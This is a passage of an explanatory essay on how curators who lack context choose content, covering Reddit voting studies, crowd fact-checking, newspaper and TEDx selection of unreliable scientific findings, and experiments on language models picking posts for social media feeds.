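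The 73% figure probably overstates how many votes people cast without knowing what they were voting on. Some posts, such as questions or one-line jokes, fit entirely in the title and need no click. The extension recorded only what people did on Reddit while signed in, so someone who had already read the article on a newspaper's website would appear to have voted without reading it. The participants were also volunteers who had responded to posts on Reddit, and Glenski and colleagues don't claim that the sample represents Reddit users.

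Facebook users seem to have a similar habit. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link first. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the total at about 80 billion such shares over the four years. This sample is vastly larger than the Reddit one, but it has its own bias. Penn State notes that people had shared these links extensively, and less widely shared links might show a different pattern. Here too, some people may have read the article elsewhere.

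### What one stray vote can do

If people vote after a glance at the title, some of their votes will be mistakes. Later voters might correct these mistakes or make them worse. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested which happens by adding votes that had nothing to do with quality.

From September 2013 to January 2014, the researchers' program selected the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Each group contained about 31,000 of the 93,019 posts, so the average quality of the groups should have been equal. The researchers checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

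One random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one random downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts that received the upvote were also 24.6% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 2,000, which very few posts do. The downvote didn't reduce a post's chance of reaching that score. Other voters therefore did not cancel out the random votes.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the effect of upvotes largely to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. In the browsing records, users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, and interest fell sharply after the 25th, where the first page ended.

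Suppose two equally good posts are competing for 25th place, the last spot on the first page, and a stray upvote decides which one gets it. In the next hour, 300 people see the winner and 100 see the loser on the second page. If 2% of them upvote, the winner gains six votes and the loser two, so a lead of one vote grows to five. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an error can grow even if nobody copies anyone else's opinion.

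The experiment's averages need some caution because at least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so a small number of hugely popular posts strongly affects the average. The timing of the vote mattered less than Glenski and Weninger expected, since a vote after an hour changed a post's average score about as much as an immediate one. The experiment supports the idea that early votes matter, but not that everything depends on the first few minutes.

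For comments, however, a random downvote cut the final score by 37% on average, while a random upvote had no significant effect on the average score. Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote can be enough to hide a comment in a long discussion, because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default.

Because the votes were random, the experiment doesn't measure which kinds of post voters like. Reddit's ranking can enlarge any small preference they have, whether for outrageous posts or pleasant ones.

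### Do hurried voters choose differently?

People who vote without reading lack context, but they don't necessarily choose more novel or divisive posts. Testing this would require comparing people's votes on posts they had opened with their votes on posts they hadn't. Glenski and colleagues didn't make this comparison because they chose to study how people voted rather than what they voted for.

The closest evidence comes from the Facebook study, where people were more likely to share political links without clicking when the content was extreme or matched their own politics. Partisans did this more than politically neutral users. This suggests that unread sharing favours partisan material. But a partisan who recognises a favourite website may have a good idea of what the article says, and might share it just as eagerly after reading it. The finding does not cover novelty.

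Researchers studying Reddit have mostly looked at which posts get high scores, without knowing who opened them. In *The Impact of Crowds on News Engagement*, Horne and Adalı (2017) studied about 72,700 articles posted in 2012 and 2013 to r/worldnews, a subreddit for international news. They compared the top 10% by score with the bottom half. The high-scoring stories were more negative and more emotional, which resembles the pattern in Upworthy's clicks, but they were also less subjective, contained more quotations and used simpler words.

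Users who post a link can keep the article's headline or write their own. In 2012, 85% of the r/worldnews titles differed from the original by at least one word. Posts with altered titles tended to score slightly higher, but the most heavily altered titles were less negative than the headlines they replaced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters simply reward bad news. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) also found higher scores for Reddit posts whose titles differed substantially from the title of the video they linked to. People who write a new title may also choose better links, so neither study shows that the rewriting itself won votes.

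Wording doesn't seem to explain much of a post's success. Horne and Adalı first reported that they could predict the ranking of posts from the text, but withdrew the claim after finding a bug in their code. The corrected program could tell the top 5% of posts from the bottom 5% with 67% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, and it did poorly when they included posts in the middle. They point to timing and the tendency of popular posts to become more popular as likely reasons. They also cite an earlier finding that Reddit users overlooked about 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them.

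False stories don't always score higher than true ones on Reddit. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) studied political posts from 2016 to 2018 on which someone had commented with a link to a fact-check. Posts averaged a score of 3,510 when the fact-check rated the claim true and 1,770 when it rated the claim false. Vosoughi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Twitter.

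It is unclear whether the fact-checks gave voters the context they needed. When users posted the same news stories and nobody linked to a fact-check, true and false stories got similar numbers of comments, which suggests that the fact-checks made a difference. But Bond and Garrett couldn't see when people voted, and readers may be more likely to check true posts that are already popular. Participants in the browsing study also rarely opened the comments before voting, so many voters would never have seen a fact-check there.

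### The same crowd with a different question

Crowds can judge news quite well when asked. In two experiments reported by MIT News, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 1,010 and 970 people how much they trusted 60 news sources, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan ones and ones that published fabricated stories. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were weighted equally, the averages correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

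According to Nieman Lab, the agreement behind that figure came largely from both groups giving very low ratings to the partisan and fabricated sites, and they disagreed much more about mainstream sources. A crowd like this could help a platform avoid the worst websites, but it would be less useful for choosing between two established newspapers.

The ratings became much less useful when the researchers excluded people who had never heard of a source. People tend to distrust unfamiliar publishers, which helped in this task because many of the bad sites were unfamiliar. Lack of context therefore pushed the crowd away from what was new to it. This distrust also penalises good publications that have just started or cover a specialised subject.

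In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans to judge articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had selected, many because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. Each participant saw only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in detail.

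The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating from eight laypeople who saw the publisher's name correlated with the average fact-checker rating at 0.58, and with 22 laypeople this rose to 0.66. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than the opinion of one. Still, when one article was true and another was not, a group of 26 laypeople rated the true one higher 86% of the time.

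Allen and colleagues' participants had little more to go on than a typical Reddit voter, so reading only the headline can't be the whole problem. Marino (2025) reports in *Spreading Misinformation with Careless Sharing* that the Facebook study's researchers suggest prompting people to read an article before sharing it. Allen and colleagues' results suggest that asking people whether a headline is accurate could also help, and their participants took only about 36 seconds per article.

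People can rank the same headlines differently depending on what they are asked. In a study by Altay and colleagues, participants rated fake stories as less accurate than true ones but more interesting if true. Suppose a Reddit crowd sees "Mayor secretly sold city's water supply" and "Council delays vote on water rates". Most people might pick the first as more interesting but the second as more likely to be accurate. An upvote isn't tied to either question, so a platform can't tell whether the voter meant "this is true", "this is funny" or "my side is right".

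The surveys differed from Reddit in other ways. Individual participants often misjudged articles, but averaging their answers worked because many of the errors cancelled out. This works best when people judge independently, whereas Reddit voters can see which posts others have already pushed up the page. Reddit users also choose what to vote on, while Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random and balanced the crowd politically. A platform that added an accuracy button anyone could press might get much worse answers, particularly if organised groups used it.

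*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment on Reddit that gives some reason for optimism. Matias worked with the moderators of r/worldnews. They listed news sites that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational, most of them tabloids. Software then added a message to a random selection of posts linking to these sites. The message encouraged readers to look for further evidence and link to it in the comments, and some versions also encouraged them to consider downvoting unreliable articles.

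Across 1,104 discussions, both messages made commenters more likely to link to evidence and lowered the articles' scores. The message that mentioned only evidence moved articles down by as many as 25 places, out of most readers' sight. The message that mentioned downvoting had no detectable effect on rank. Matias had feared that extra comments would push the articles up the rankings.

The evidence for these effects on scores and rank is weaker than one might expect from a randomised experiment. Matias's preregistered analysis found no clear effect on rank, and the 25-place drop comes from a later analysis that accounted for articles competing on the same page. In addition, the messages appeared in the discussions, which most voters in the browsing study did not open before voting. A few early readers may have changed their votes, and the ranking may then have amplified the change, as it did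 with the random votes.

Accuracy is also too narrow a standard for choosing a front page. A trivial headline, such as one saying the post office will close on Sunday, could get a nearly perfect rating, and an accurate headline can still set one group against another. Allen and colleagues propose combining crowd ratings with expert judgements and other signals to rank doubtful articles lower in a feed. They estimate that ten ratings of an article would cost about 90 cents.

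## Journalists and TEDx volunteers who choose scientific claims

Most people have some sense of whether a headline about a mayor is plausible, but much less to go on when the headline is about a gene for depression. The person deciding whether to print it often has no training in genetics. Journalists make such choices daily, as do the volunteers who organise TEDx events, which are local conferences licensed by TED, a nonprofit known for its short talks.

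Journalists and TEDx volunteers are a close but imperfect example of curators who can't judge the field they select from. Journalists also work from press releases and to deadlines, and both groups want an audience, so a poor choice may come from any of these or from a lack of expertise.

### The odds against an unexpected result

An honest curator who picks only from careful studies will still pass on more false results by preferring unexpected ones. To see why, suppose all studies have 80% *power* (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) and a 5% *false-positive rate* (the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist).

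Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, half of which are true. Their studies detect 400 of the true ideas and wrongly support 25 of the false ones, so 94% of the positive results are true. If they then test 1,000 long shots, of which only one in ten is true, their studies detect 80 true ideas and wrongly support 45 false ones, so only 64% of the positive results are true.

| Ideas that are true | True ideas with a positive result | False ideas with a positive result | Positive results that are true |
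|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A curator who picks at random from all 550 positive results will pick a true one 87% of the time, compared with 64% for a curator who always picks a long shot. The gap is wider when studies are weaker. With 20% power, 80% of the positive results in the first group are true, compared with 31% in the second.

If another team independently repeats a long-shot study and also gets a positive result, the probability that the idea is true rises from 64% to 97%. If the second result is negative, the probability falls to 27%. A curator who likes unexpected results could therefore still choose mostly reliable ones by waiting for one successful replication.

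The calculation depends on how likely the ideas really were, which specialists can usually estimate better than the public. Specialists may have expected a result that astonishes newspaper readers, and in that case picking it would not make the selection less reliable.

Published findings seem to hold up less often than the long shots in the table. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers in fields such as psychology and economics. About 49% of the papers held up, though the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. The typical effect was less than half as large as first reported. Either most of the ideas were long shots, or more than 5% of the false ones produced positive results, for instance because researchers analysed their data in several ways. But a failed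 replication doesn't prove the original finding false, since a real effect may be smaller than first reported or appear only in some circumstances.

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 100 attempts to replicate psychology studies. Attempts succeeded less often when the replicating researchers rated the original finding as more surprising, as the arithmetic predicts, but this evidence was inconclusive by the paper's own statistical standard.

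### Media attention and predicted replication

It is hard to check whether journalists pick less reliable results, because researchers have repeated only a small fraction of published studies. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) tried to address this with a program that estimates a paper's chance of replicating from its text. They trained it on 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, then applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years.

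The average score was 0.42, or roughly a 42% chance of replicating, and papers that got more media attention had lower scores. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023) describes media attention as the strongest correlate of predicted failure to replicate. Uzzi attributes this to the media's preference for surprising and controversial findings, which may be the least likely to replicate.

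This is plausible, but the result is only as good as the program. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates among the 388 training entries, and three papers with conflicting labels. Duplicates can make a program look better than it is, because it may meet the same paper in training and again in the test. Here they may not have mattered much. After removing the duplicates and conflicting labels and retuning the program, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos got 70% of papers right, compared with 68% for the original. (Kellogg Insight gives the original figure as about 75%, perhaps from a different measure of performance.)

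Their other criticism is more serious. They compared the program's scores with 220 measures of language and found significant correlations for 75 of them, when chance alone would produce about 11. Five remained significant under a stricter test. For example, papers that named more people, places and organisations got lower scores.

Suppose that papers about dating name more places than papers about memory, and that journalists write about dating more often. The program might give the dating papers lower scores because of their wording. Media attention would then correlate with low scores even if the dating papers replicated as well as the memory papers.

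AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* describes a separate critique, led by the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett. The critics argued that 388 papers were far too few, that the 14,126 papers came from very different journals and subfields, and that scientists could raise their scores by changing their wording. Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both groups in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). According to AI Snake Oil, which is not a neutral source, the reply didn't address the substance of the criticisms. AI Snake Oil acknowledges that the researchers checked whether a program trained on one subfield worked on another, but objects that the training papers came from prestigious journals and had all seemed important enough to repeat. The prestige objection has limited force, since the 14,126 papers also came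 from leading journals.

Later attempts give little reason to trust such programs more. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports on three AI systems that imitated experts' judgements of replicability moderately well but couldn't tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

The pattern may also be specific to psychology. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* reports that, in a set of cancer biology experiments, those that fully replicated had received more online attention than the others. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a link between press coverage and failed replication, but the link still needs to be tested with actual replications.

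### First findings and missing corrections

Medical research allows such a test because dozens of teams may study the same question. Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, collected 4,723 studies that linked a possible cause or biological marker to a condition such as depression, Parkinson's disease or breast cancer. Each study belonged to a *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many studies on one question. The researchers then searched for English-language newspaper articles published within a month of each study.

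Newspapers covered 156 of the studies. They covered 13.1% of the first studies on a question and 2.4% of the later ones. Of the studies that newspapers covered, the meta-analyses confirmed 34% of the first studies and 56% of the later ones. A study counted as confirmed if it agreed with the meta-analysis about whether there was an effect and in which direction, and didn't overstate the effect by more than double. Some of the unconfirmed studies had therefore found a real effect but exaggerated it.

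Newspapers' preference for first findings explains only part of the problem. First studies made up 9% of the collection but 34% of what newspapers covered. If coverage had matched the collection's mix of first and later studies, and each kind had still held up at the same rate, about 54% of the covered results would have been confirmed instead of 49%.

Newspapers' preference for first findings also depended on the subject. For risks that readers can do something about, such as smoking or eating red meat, they covered 12.8% of first studies and 9.7% of later ones. For genes, brain scans and other things readers can't change, they covered 13.1% of first studies and 1.2% of later ones. Perhaps a study doesn't have to be new to interest readers if they can act on it. The comparison is rough because newspapers covered only five first studies of risks that readers can do something about.

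Newspapers covered none of the 174 first studies that found no effect. They ran 234 articles about 35 first studies that meta-analyses later contradicted, but only four articles reported a contradiction.

In 2003, a study in *Science* linked a gene to depression in people who had been through stressful events, and 50 newspaper articles reported it. Another nine articles reported two later studies that confirmed the link, but none reported the 11 that failed to find it. When a meta-analysis contradicted the claim in 2009, four articles mentioned it. A reporter who followed the subject only in newspapers could have seen 59 articles for the link and at most four against it, a poor basis for judging the next study of the same kind.

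*Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) had earlier suggested the same pattern in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It examined the ten studies of the disorder that got the most newspaper coverage in the 1990s. Seven were the first to investigate their question, and later research refuted or weakened the findings of all seven.

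### Weak designs, press releases and deadlines

A reporter can get some idea of a study's strength from its design, without waiting years for a meta-analysis. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only in treatment. In an *observational study*, they record what people do anyway, and people who take vitamins, for example, may also exercise more.

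Selvaraj, Borkar and Prasad (2014), in *Media Coverage of Medical Journals*, compared 75 studies covered by five large American newspapers with 75 from five leading medical journals. Randomised trials made up 17% of the newspapers' selection and 35% of the journals'. The observational studies the newspapers covered were also smaller, with a median of 1,984 participants compared with 21,136 for those in the journals.

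One issue of *The New England Journal of Medicine* included both an observational study that linked statins, the common cholesterol drugs, to fewer cancer deaths and a large randomised trial in which a new drug prolonged the lives of women with advanced breast cancer. A news search found 311 stories about the statin study and 77 about the trial. But far more readers take statins than have advanced breast cancer, so editors may have preferred the statin study without misjudging the evidence.

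Newspapers don't seem to prefer weak study designs when the journals are equally good. Wang, Bolland and colleagues (2015), in *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials*, followed 171 studies from seven leading medical journals. At least one major newspaper covered 38% of the observational studies and 34% of the randomised trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the studies that Selvaraj and colleagues found in newspapers came from less prestigious journals, so the imbalance they found may have more to do with which journals journalists draw on.

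Still, reporters who recognised and valued strong evidence should have favoured the trials. Wang and colleagues' result is what we would expect if reporters chose studies without regard to design, either because they couldn't judge it or because they had other priorities.

The journals published editorials about 69% of the trials and 48% of the observational studies. But they issued press releases for only 18% of the trials, compared with 49% of the observational studies. (These figures exclude *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which doesn't issue press releases.) The journals seem to have picked one set of studies for doctors and another for the public. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because medical journals have plenty of people who understand study design.

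Press releases may strongly affect which studies journalists notice. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* compared 273 studies by their Altmetric score, which tracks mentions in news stories, blogs and social media. Studies with a press release averaged 156, more than 20 times the average for the rest. Press officers presumably choose studies they expect to attract attention, so some of that gap would exist without the releases. But this also means that a reporter who works from press releases is choosing among studies already selected for their likely appeal.

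Deadlines also limit how much context reporters can get. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues cite interviews in which most science journalists said they had trouble finding independent scientists willing to help. A reporter may know what to ask about a study but find nobody to answer in time. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest asking outside experts which studies deserve coverage, instead of calling them for a quotation after the editor has decided. They recommend testing this before newspapers adopt it widely.

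### Experts who doubt a result and still promote it

Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain why journalists choose unreliable claims, because scientists also cite such claims more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that three large projects had tried to replicate. Half had failed to replicate. These had 153 more citations on average than the papers that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned it.

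Experts had expected many of these failures. Before the replications, researchers bet on the outcomes in *prediction markets*, where the price of a bet shows how likely the traders think success is. The prices predicted the results well. Papers that the traders doubted had more citations.

Specialists could pick out doubtful findings when asked to bet, yet reviewers with similar expertise had approved these papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting. They acknowledge that their data can't show this, and the people who bet may not be the ones who reviewed the papers.

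The link between citations and replication is also uncertain. Dougherty and Horne found no relationship between citations and success in 190 replications, and Wu and colleagues found none between citations and their program's scores. The difference that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, so it may partly reflect a few famous papers. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that a published failure was associated with 14% fewer citations over 14 years, which suggests some correction. None of these studies found that scientists cite reliable papers more, although one would hope for that from expert curators.

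What scientists cite also depends partly on what journalists cover. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a study of a 12-week strike at *The New York Times* in 1978, when staff kept a list of the medical articles they would have covered. Outside the strike, articles from *The New England Journal of Medicine* that the newspaper covered got 73% more citations in the following year than articles it didn't cover. The articles on the strike list had no such advantage. The newspaper was apparently bringing research to scientists' attention, not just picking articles they would have cited anyway.

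### What people without training can tell

An untrained curator might still notice that a claim sounds unlikely. The British Psychological Society gives the example of a study about the psychological effect of looking at a statue. After the study failed to replicate, its lead author called it "outright silly".

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Fourteen had replicated and 13 hadn't, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. Participants got 59% right, compared with the 52% they would have got by answering "yes" every time. Accuracy rose to 67% when participants also learned how strong the original evidence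 was.

This modest ability improves a curator's choices only if they publish the findings they believe. Suppose half of a large pile of findings would replicate, and the curator is equally good at recognising those that would and those that wouldn't. If they publish the findings they believe, 59% will replicate, but only 41% will if they publish the ones they find hard to believe because those make better stories. With information about the evidence, these figures become 67% and 33%, so a better-informed curator who wanted hard-to-believe findings would choose even worse.

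As with Reddit votes, which claims get chosen depends largely on whether people select for interest or accuracy. Context helps curators only if they use it to decide what to trust.

The findings in this experiment came from social science, where everyone has some experience to draw on. Decades around other people give a person reason to doubt that a statue will change how they think, but not to doubt a claim about T-cell receptors, so 59% is probably too high for immunology. The researchers also told participants how strong the evidence was, which a journalist would have to work out from the paper or find a statistician to assess.

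### TED's letter to its volunteers

TEDx organisers face a similar task without a newsroom's support. TED provides the name and the rules, and local teams choose the speakers. By December 2012, these teams had held more than 5,700 events in less than four years, according to NHPR's *TED's Fight Against Bad Science* (2012).

Some of the talks embarrassed TED, which withdrew one on "Vortex Mathematics". Skeptic Ink, a blog network, described an outcry among Spanish speakers over a women's event in Valencia that promoted superstition and quackery, and made similar complaints about an event in Bogotá. Big Think mentions a talk that was little more than scientific-sounding words, which the Stanford physicist Jay Wacker dismissed with an expletive. A physicist could tell at once that the words didn't fit together, but an organiser who has never studied physics might find a talk on real quantum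 theory just as strange.

Lara Stein, the TEDx director, acknowledged in *TEDx tries to stamp out bad science in its own ranks* (2013) that TED had dealt with most complaints one at a time. In December 2012, Stein and Emily McManus, the editor of TED.com, sent all organisers a public letter. It defined bad science, listed warning signs, and named topics that had caused trouble before, including genetically modified food, food as medicine and unorthodox autism research. The warning signs went beyond the science itself, so organisers who couldn't assess an experiment could still use them. Stein and McManus also wrote that organisers were responsible for vetting speakers and could lose their licences for presenting bad science.

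McManus explained the thinking to the astronomer Phil Plait, who had heard one or two doubtful talks at an event in Boulder, Colorado. In Syfy Wire's *TEDx Talks*, McManus says that non-scientists find it intimidating to judge science on its merits, and that "it's easy to get shouted down or overtalked when you're feeling insecure". Organisers may therefore not act on their suspicions. A written list gives volunteers something to point to when a confident speaker objects, even if it doesn't teach them any science.

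The list of topics is a cruder tool because serious researchers also study autism and genetically modified crops, and an organiser who avoided these subjects altogether would turn good speakers away. The list is also based on past scandals, so it does not protect against the next fashionable theory.

These cases don't show how often TEDx organisers choose badly. If each of the 5,700 events had ten talks, 50 scandals would be less than 0.1% of talks, but that could be an undercount. Most complaints came from people looking for pseudoscience, who would notice a talk on homeopathy but might miss one on a weak brain-scan study. A proper estimate would need specialists to rate a random sample of talks.

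Even that wouldn't show whether the organisers favoured doubtful science. People whom journals and universities have rejected have more reason to look for another platform, so a team that picked speakers at random from the applicants would book some of them too. To detect a preference, the specialists would also have to rate the proposals that the organisers rejected.

The causes are also hard to separate here. Organisers may have been unable to spot a bad talk, afraid to refuse it or unwilling to give up a popular one. The letter's definitions, list and threat to revoke licences addressed all three at once, so even a clear fall in complaints afterwards wouldn't have shown which cause had mattered.

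TED's own staff didn't always do better. The Daily Dot pointed out that the main conference hosted Felisa Wolfe-Simon in 2011, a NASA scientist who claimed to have found arsenic-based life, although many scientists disputed the claim. An organiser with no knowledge of biology could have asked whether another laboratory had repeated the result, which might have raised doubts that a check of her credentials would not.

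## Language models that choose posts

A language model is trained on text about almost every subject, so it might be a better curator than a volunteer TEDx organiser who may know nothing about biology, or a hurried voter on Reddit. A model also doesn't have an audience unless someone gives it one, so its choices can show what a curator picks when there are no click counts to follow.

General knowledge is only part of context, though. A model given just the text of a post has no information about who wrote it, whether that person is usually right, or what the post was replying to.

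### Where models help to choose

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent uses of language models to choose posts. In October 2025 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that Grok would take over all ranking on the platform and process more than 100 million posts a day. By November Grok was ranking the "Following" feed as well as the "For You" feed. In December Instagram launched a tool that uses AI to summarize a user's interests and lets the user adjust which videos appear. In 2026 Bluesky launched Attie, an app in which users describe the feed they want and Anthropic's Claude builds it.

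Attie starts from a user's request, while the code that X published in 2026 still scores posts by the actions it predicts users will take, so a model based on Grok could favour posts that draw angry replies, much as the older system did. Pagan and colleagues tested a simpler task, in which a model reads a hundred posts and picks ten. Their results therefore reflect the models' own biases and may not match what users of X or Attie see.

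### Ten posts from every hundred

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5,000 posts each from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a program drew 100 posts from one platform at random and asked a model for the ten best. The model saw no author names, dates or like counts, and nothing about the person who would read the selection.

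Each request opened with one of six instructions. The "neutral" one was only "Rank these posts." With the other five, the researchers asked for posts that were informative, would start a debate, would get the most likes, shares and comments, would go viral, or would interest a general audience. They ran 100 trials of each of the 54 combinations of three models, three platforms and six instructions. The models made 54,000 choices across these 5,400 trials. The paper reports 540,000 selections, but that is the number of posts the models were shown.

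A program scored every post for polarisation from 0 to 1 and sorted it by topic. The table shows how much the chosen posts differed from the full set, averaged over models and platforms.

| Instruction | Change in polarisation score | Change in share of news posts |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | +0.231 | +25 points |
| Neutral | +0.208 | +22 points |
| Engaging | +0.157 | +17 points |
| Informative | +0.149 | +13 points |
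| Popular and general, averaged | about +0.02 | +1 point |

As expected, models asked for debate chose posts with high polarisation scores. But even the neutral prompt, which asked for neither debate nor engagement, raised the polarisation score more than telling the models to seek likes and comments did. Pagan and colleagues conclude that leaving out an objective doesn't make a model neutral, and that its default behaviour is a form of editorial choice.

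Toxicity depended much more on the request. The next table gives the change in average toxicity, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Asked for engaging posts | Asked for informative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.028 | −0.055 |

The posts available to choose from had an average toxicity score of about 0.13. Claude's "engaging" selections were roughly twice as toxic as that, and its "informative" ones contained hardly any toxicity. Claude and Gemini also chose clearly more negative posts when asked for engagement.

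The models had no engagement data, so these choices must reflect what they had learned about which kinds of post draw a response. The choices may be good forecasts, since hostile posts often do well on real platforms. A company that gives this instruction gets roughly what it asked for, though it may not have expected the toxicity.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change which posts a model selects. Asking for "popular/viral" posts led to more cheerful and less polarised selections than asking for "the most engagement", though the two requests sound nearly the same. Someone writing a one-line instruction for a feed would have trouble predicting this difference without a test.

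### Divisive posts or just news?

The polarisation score may not measure polarisation very well. The same program produced the score and sorted the posts by topic, and on all three platforms the average score was almost identical to the share of posts about news and social concerns. The two figures were 0.45 and 45% on Twitter/X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit.

The score and the share of news also rose together when the models chose posts. In the first table, the score rose by 0.208 where the share of news rose by 22 points, and by 0.157 where it rose by 17 points. These increases are about what we would see if the score were little more than an estimate of whether a post is news.

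Not all news is divisive. "Flood closes the bridge on Route 9" and "Their voters don't care who drowns" could both count as news and social concern, but only the second sets groups against each other. A model that prefers this topic will select more of both. To find out whether it also favors divisive posts, researchers would need to have people rate how divisive the news posts are, then check whether the model picks the more divisive ones more often.

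The toxicity scores give some reason to doubt that the models generally favor hostile posts. Across the four instructions other than "engaging" and "informative", the average change in toxicity was close to zero. If the models selected insults by default, they should have raised it. This isn't conclusive, because a post can be divisive in polite language.

Another explanation for why the neutral instruction produced so much news is that every request ended by asking the model to rank the posts "from most to least relevant", without saying to whom. A photograph of somebody's new kitchen is relevant to their friends, but if the reader could be anyone, a post about an election is a sensible choice. On Twitter/X, the neutral instruction cut the share of posts about daily life from 29% to about 5%.

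Stating a purpose made a large difference. When asked for posts that would interest a general audience, the models chose slightly less news on Twitter/X than a random draw would have. When asked for posts that would inform the same audience, they raised the share of news by 19 points, compared with 35 under the neutral instruction. The models may therefore have favored news under the neutral instruction partly because they inferred a purpose that wasn't stated, and stating one could be an easy fix for some feeds. The finding still matters in practice because people do give models vague instructions.

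The researchers also cut every post at 200 characters, since a hundred full posts would have made each request long and expensive. If a Reddit post opened with an outrageous claim and spent three paragraphs rebutting it, the model would have received only the claim. Reddit users who vote after reading only the title have a similar problem. The experiment can't show whether the models would have chosen differently after reading the full posts.

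On Twitter/X, the models also favoured left-leaning authors. These authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and right-leaning authors wrote 43%. Among the selected posts, the left-leaning share was 9 points higher on average and the right-leaning share about 4 points lower. On these averages, right-leaning authors would still have written more of the selected posts, by 39% to 27%, although Pagan and colleagues say that the selections invert the platform's political composition. The sample had only 279 authors, and two other language models had inferred their politics from profiles and posts. The models favoured left-leaning authors most when they looked for controversy and hardly at all when they looked for popular posts.

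### How small is an R² of 0.055?

Pagan and colleagues summarise the strength of each preference with *R²*, the share of the variation in the model's choices that goes along with a feature of the posts, such as polarisation. It ranges from 0, where a post's polarisation score doesn't help predict whether the model chose it, to 1, where the score predicts the choice exactly. The average R² was 0.055 for polarisation, 0.023 for topic and 0.017 for toxicity.

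These numbers are small, but the feed can still change a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 posts are news, and a model picks eight news posts and two others. The share of news doubles from 40% to 80%, yet R² is only 0.07. The model left out 32 of the 40 news posts, so knowing a post is news doesn't help much in guessing whether the model picked it. R² measures how predictable the choices are, but a reader will care more about how the ten chosen posts differ from the hundred.

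The figure for polarisation is probably too high. The researchers calculated it with this formula, where *d* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

**R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)**

Under the formula R² = *d*²/(*d*² + 4), an R² of 0.055 means that *d* is about 0.48, so the averages of the two groups differ by roughly half a standard deviation. But the 4 is correct only when the groups are the same size, and here the pool had ten times as many posts as the selection. Adjusting for the sizes replaces the 4 with about 12, which lowers R² to about 0.02 for the same *d*.

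That would put polarisation slightly below topic, whose figure doesn't depend on this formula, so the claim that polarisation is the strongest predictor is less certain. But polarisation still ranked first when the researchers trained a program to predict the models' choices from all the features together. No single feature explained much, but the models' choices were fairly predictable. Given one chosen post and one rejected post, the program would typically rate the chosen one higher about 75% of the time.

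### Centrists lose ground

The same team avoided several of these problems in a second experiment. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 tweets by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about themselves, so nobody had to guess their politics. The 100 tweets in each set came from about the same period. The researchers kept the six instructions, replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and left out the polarisation score.

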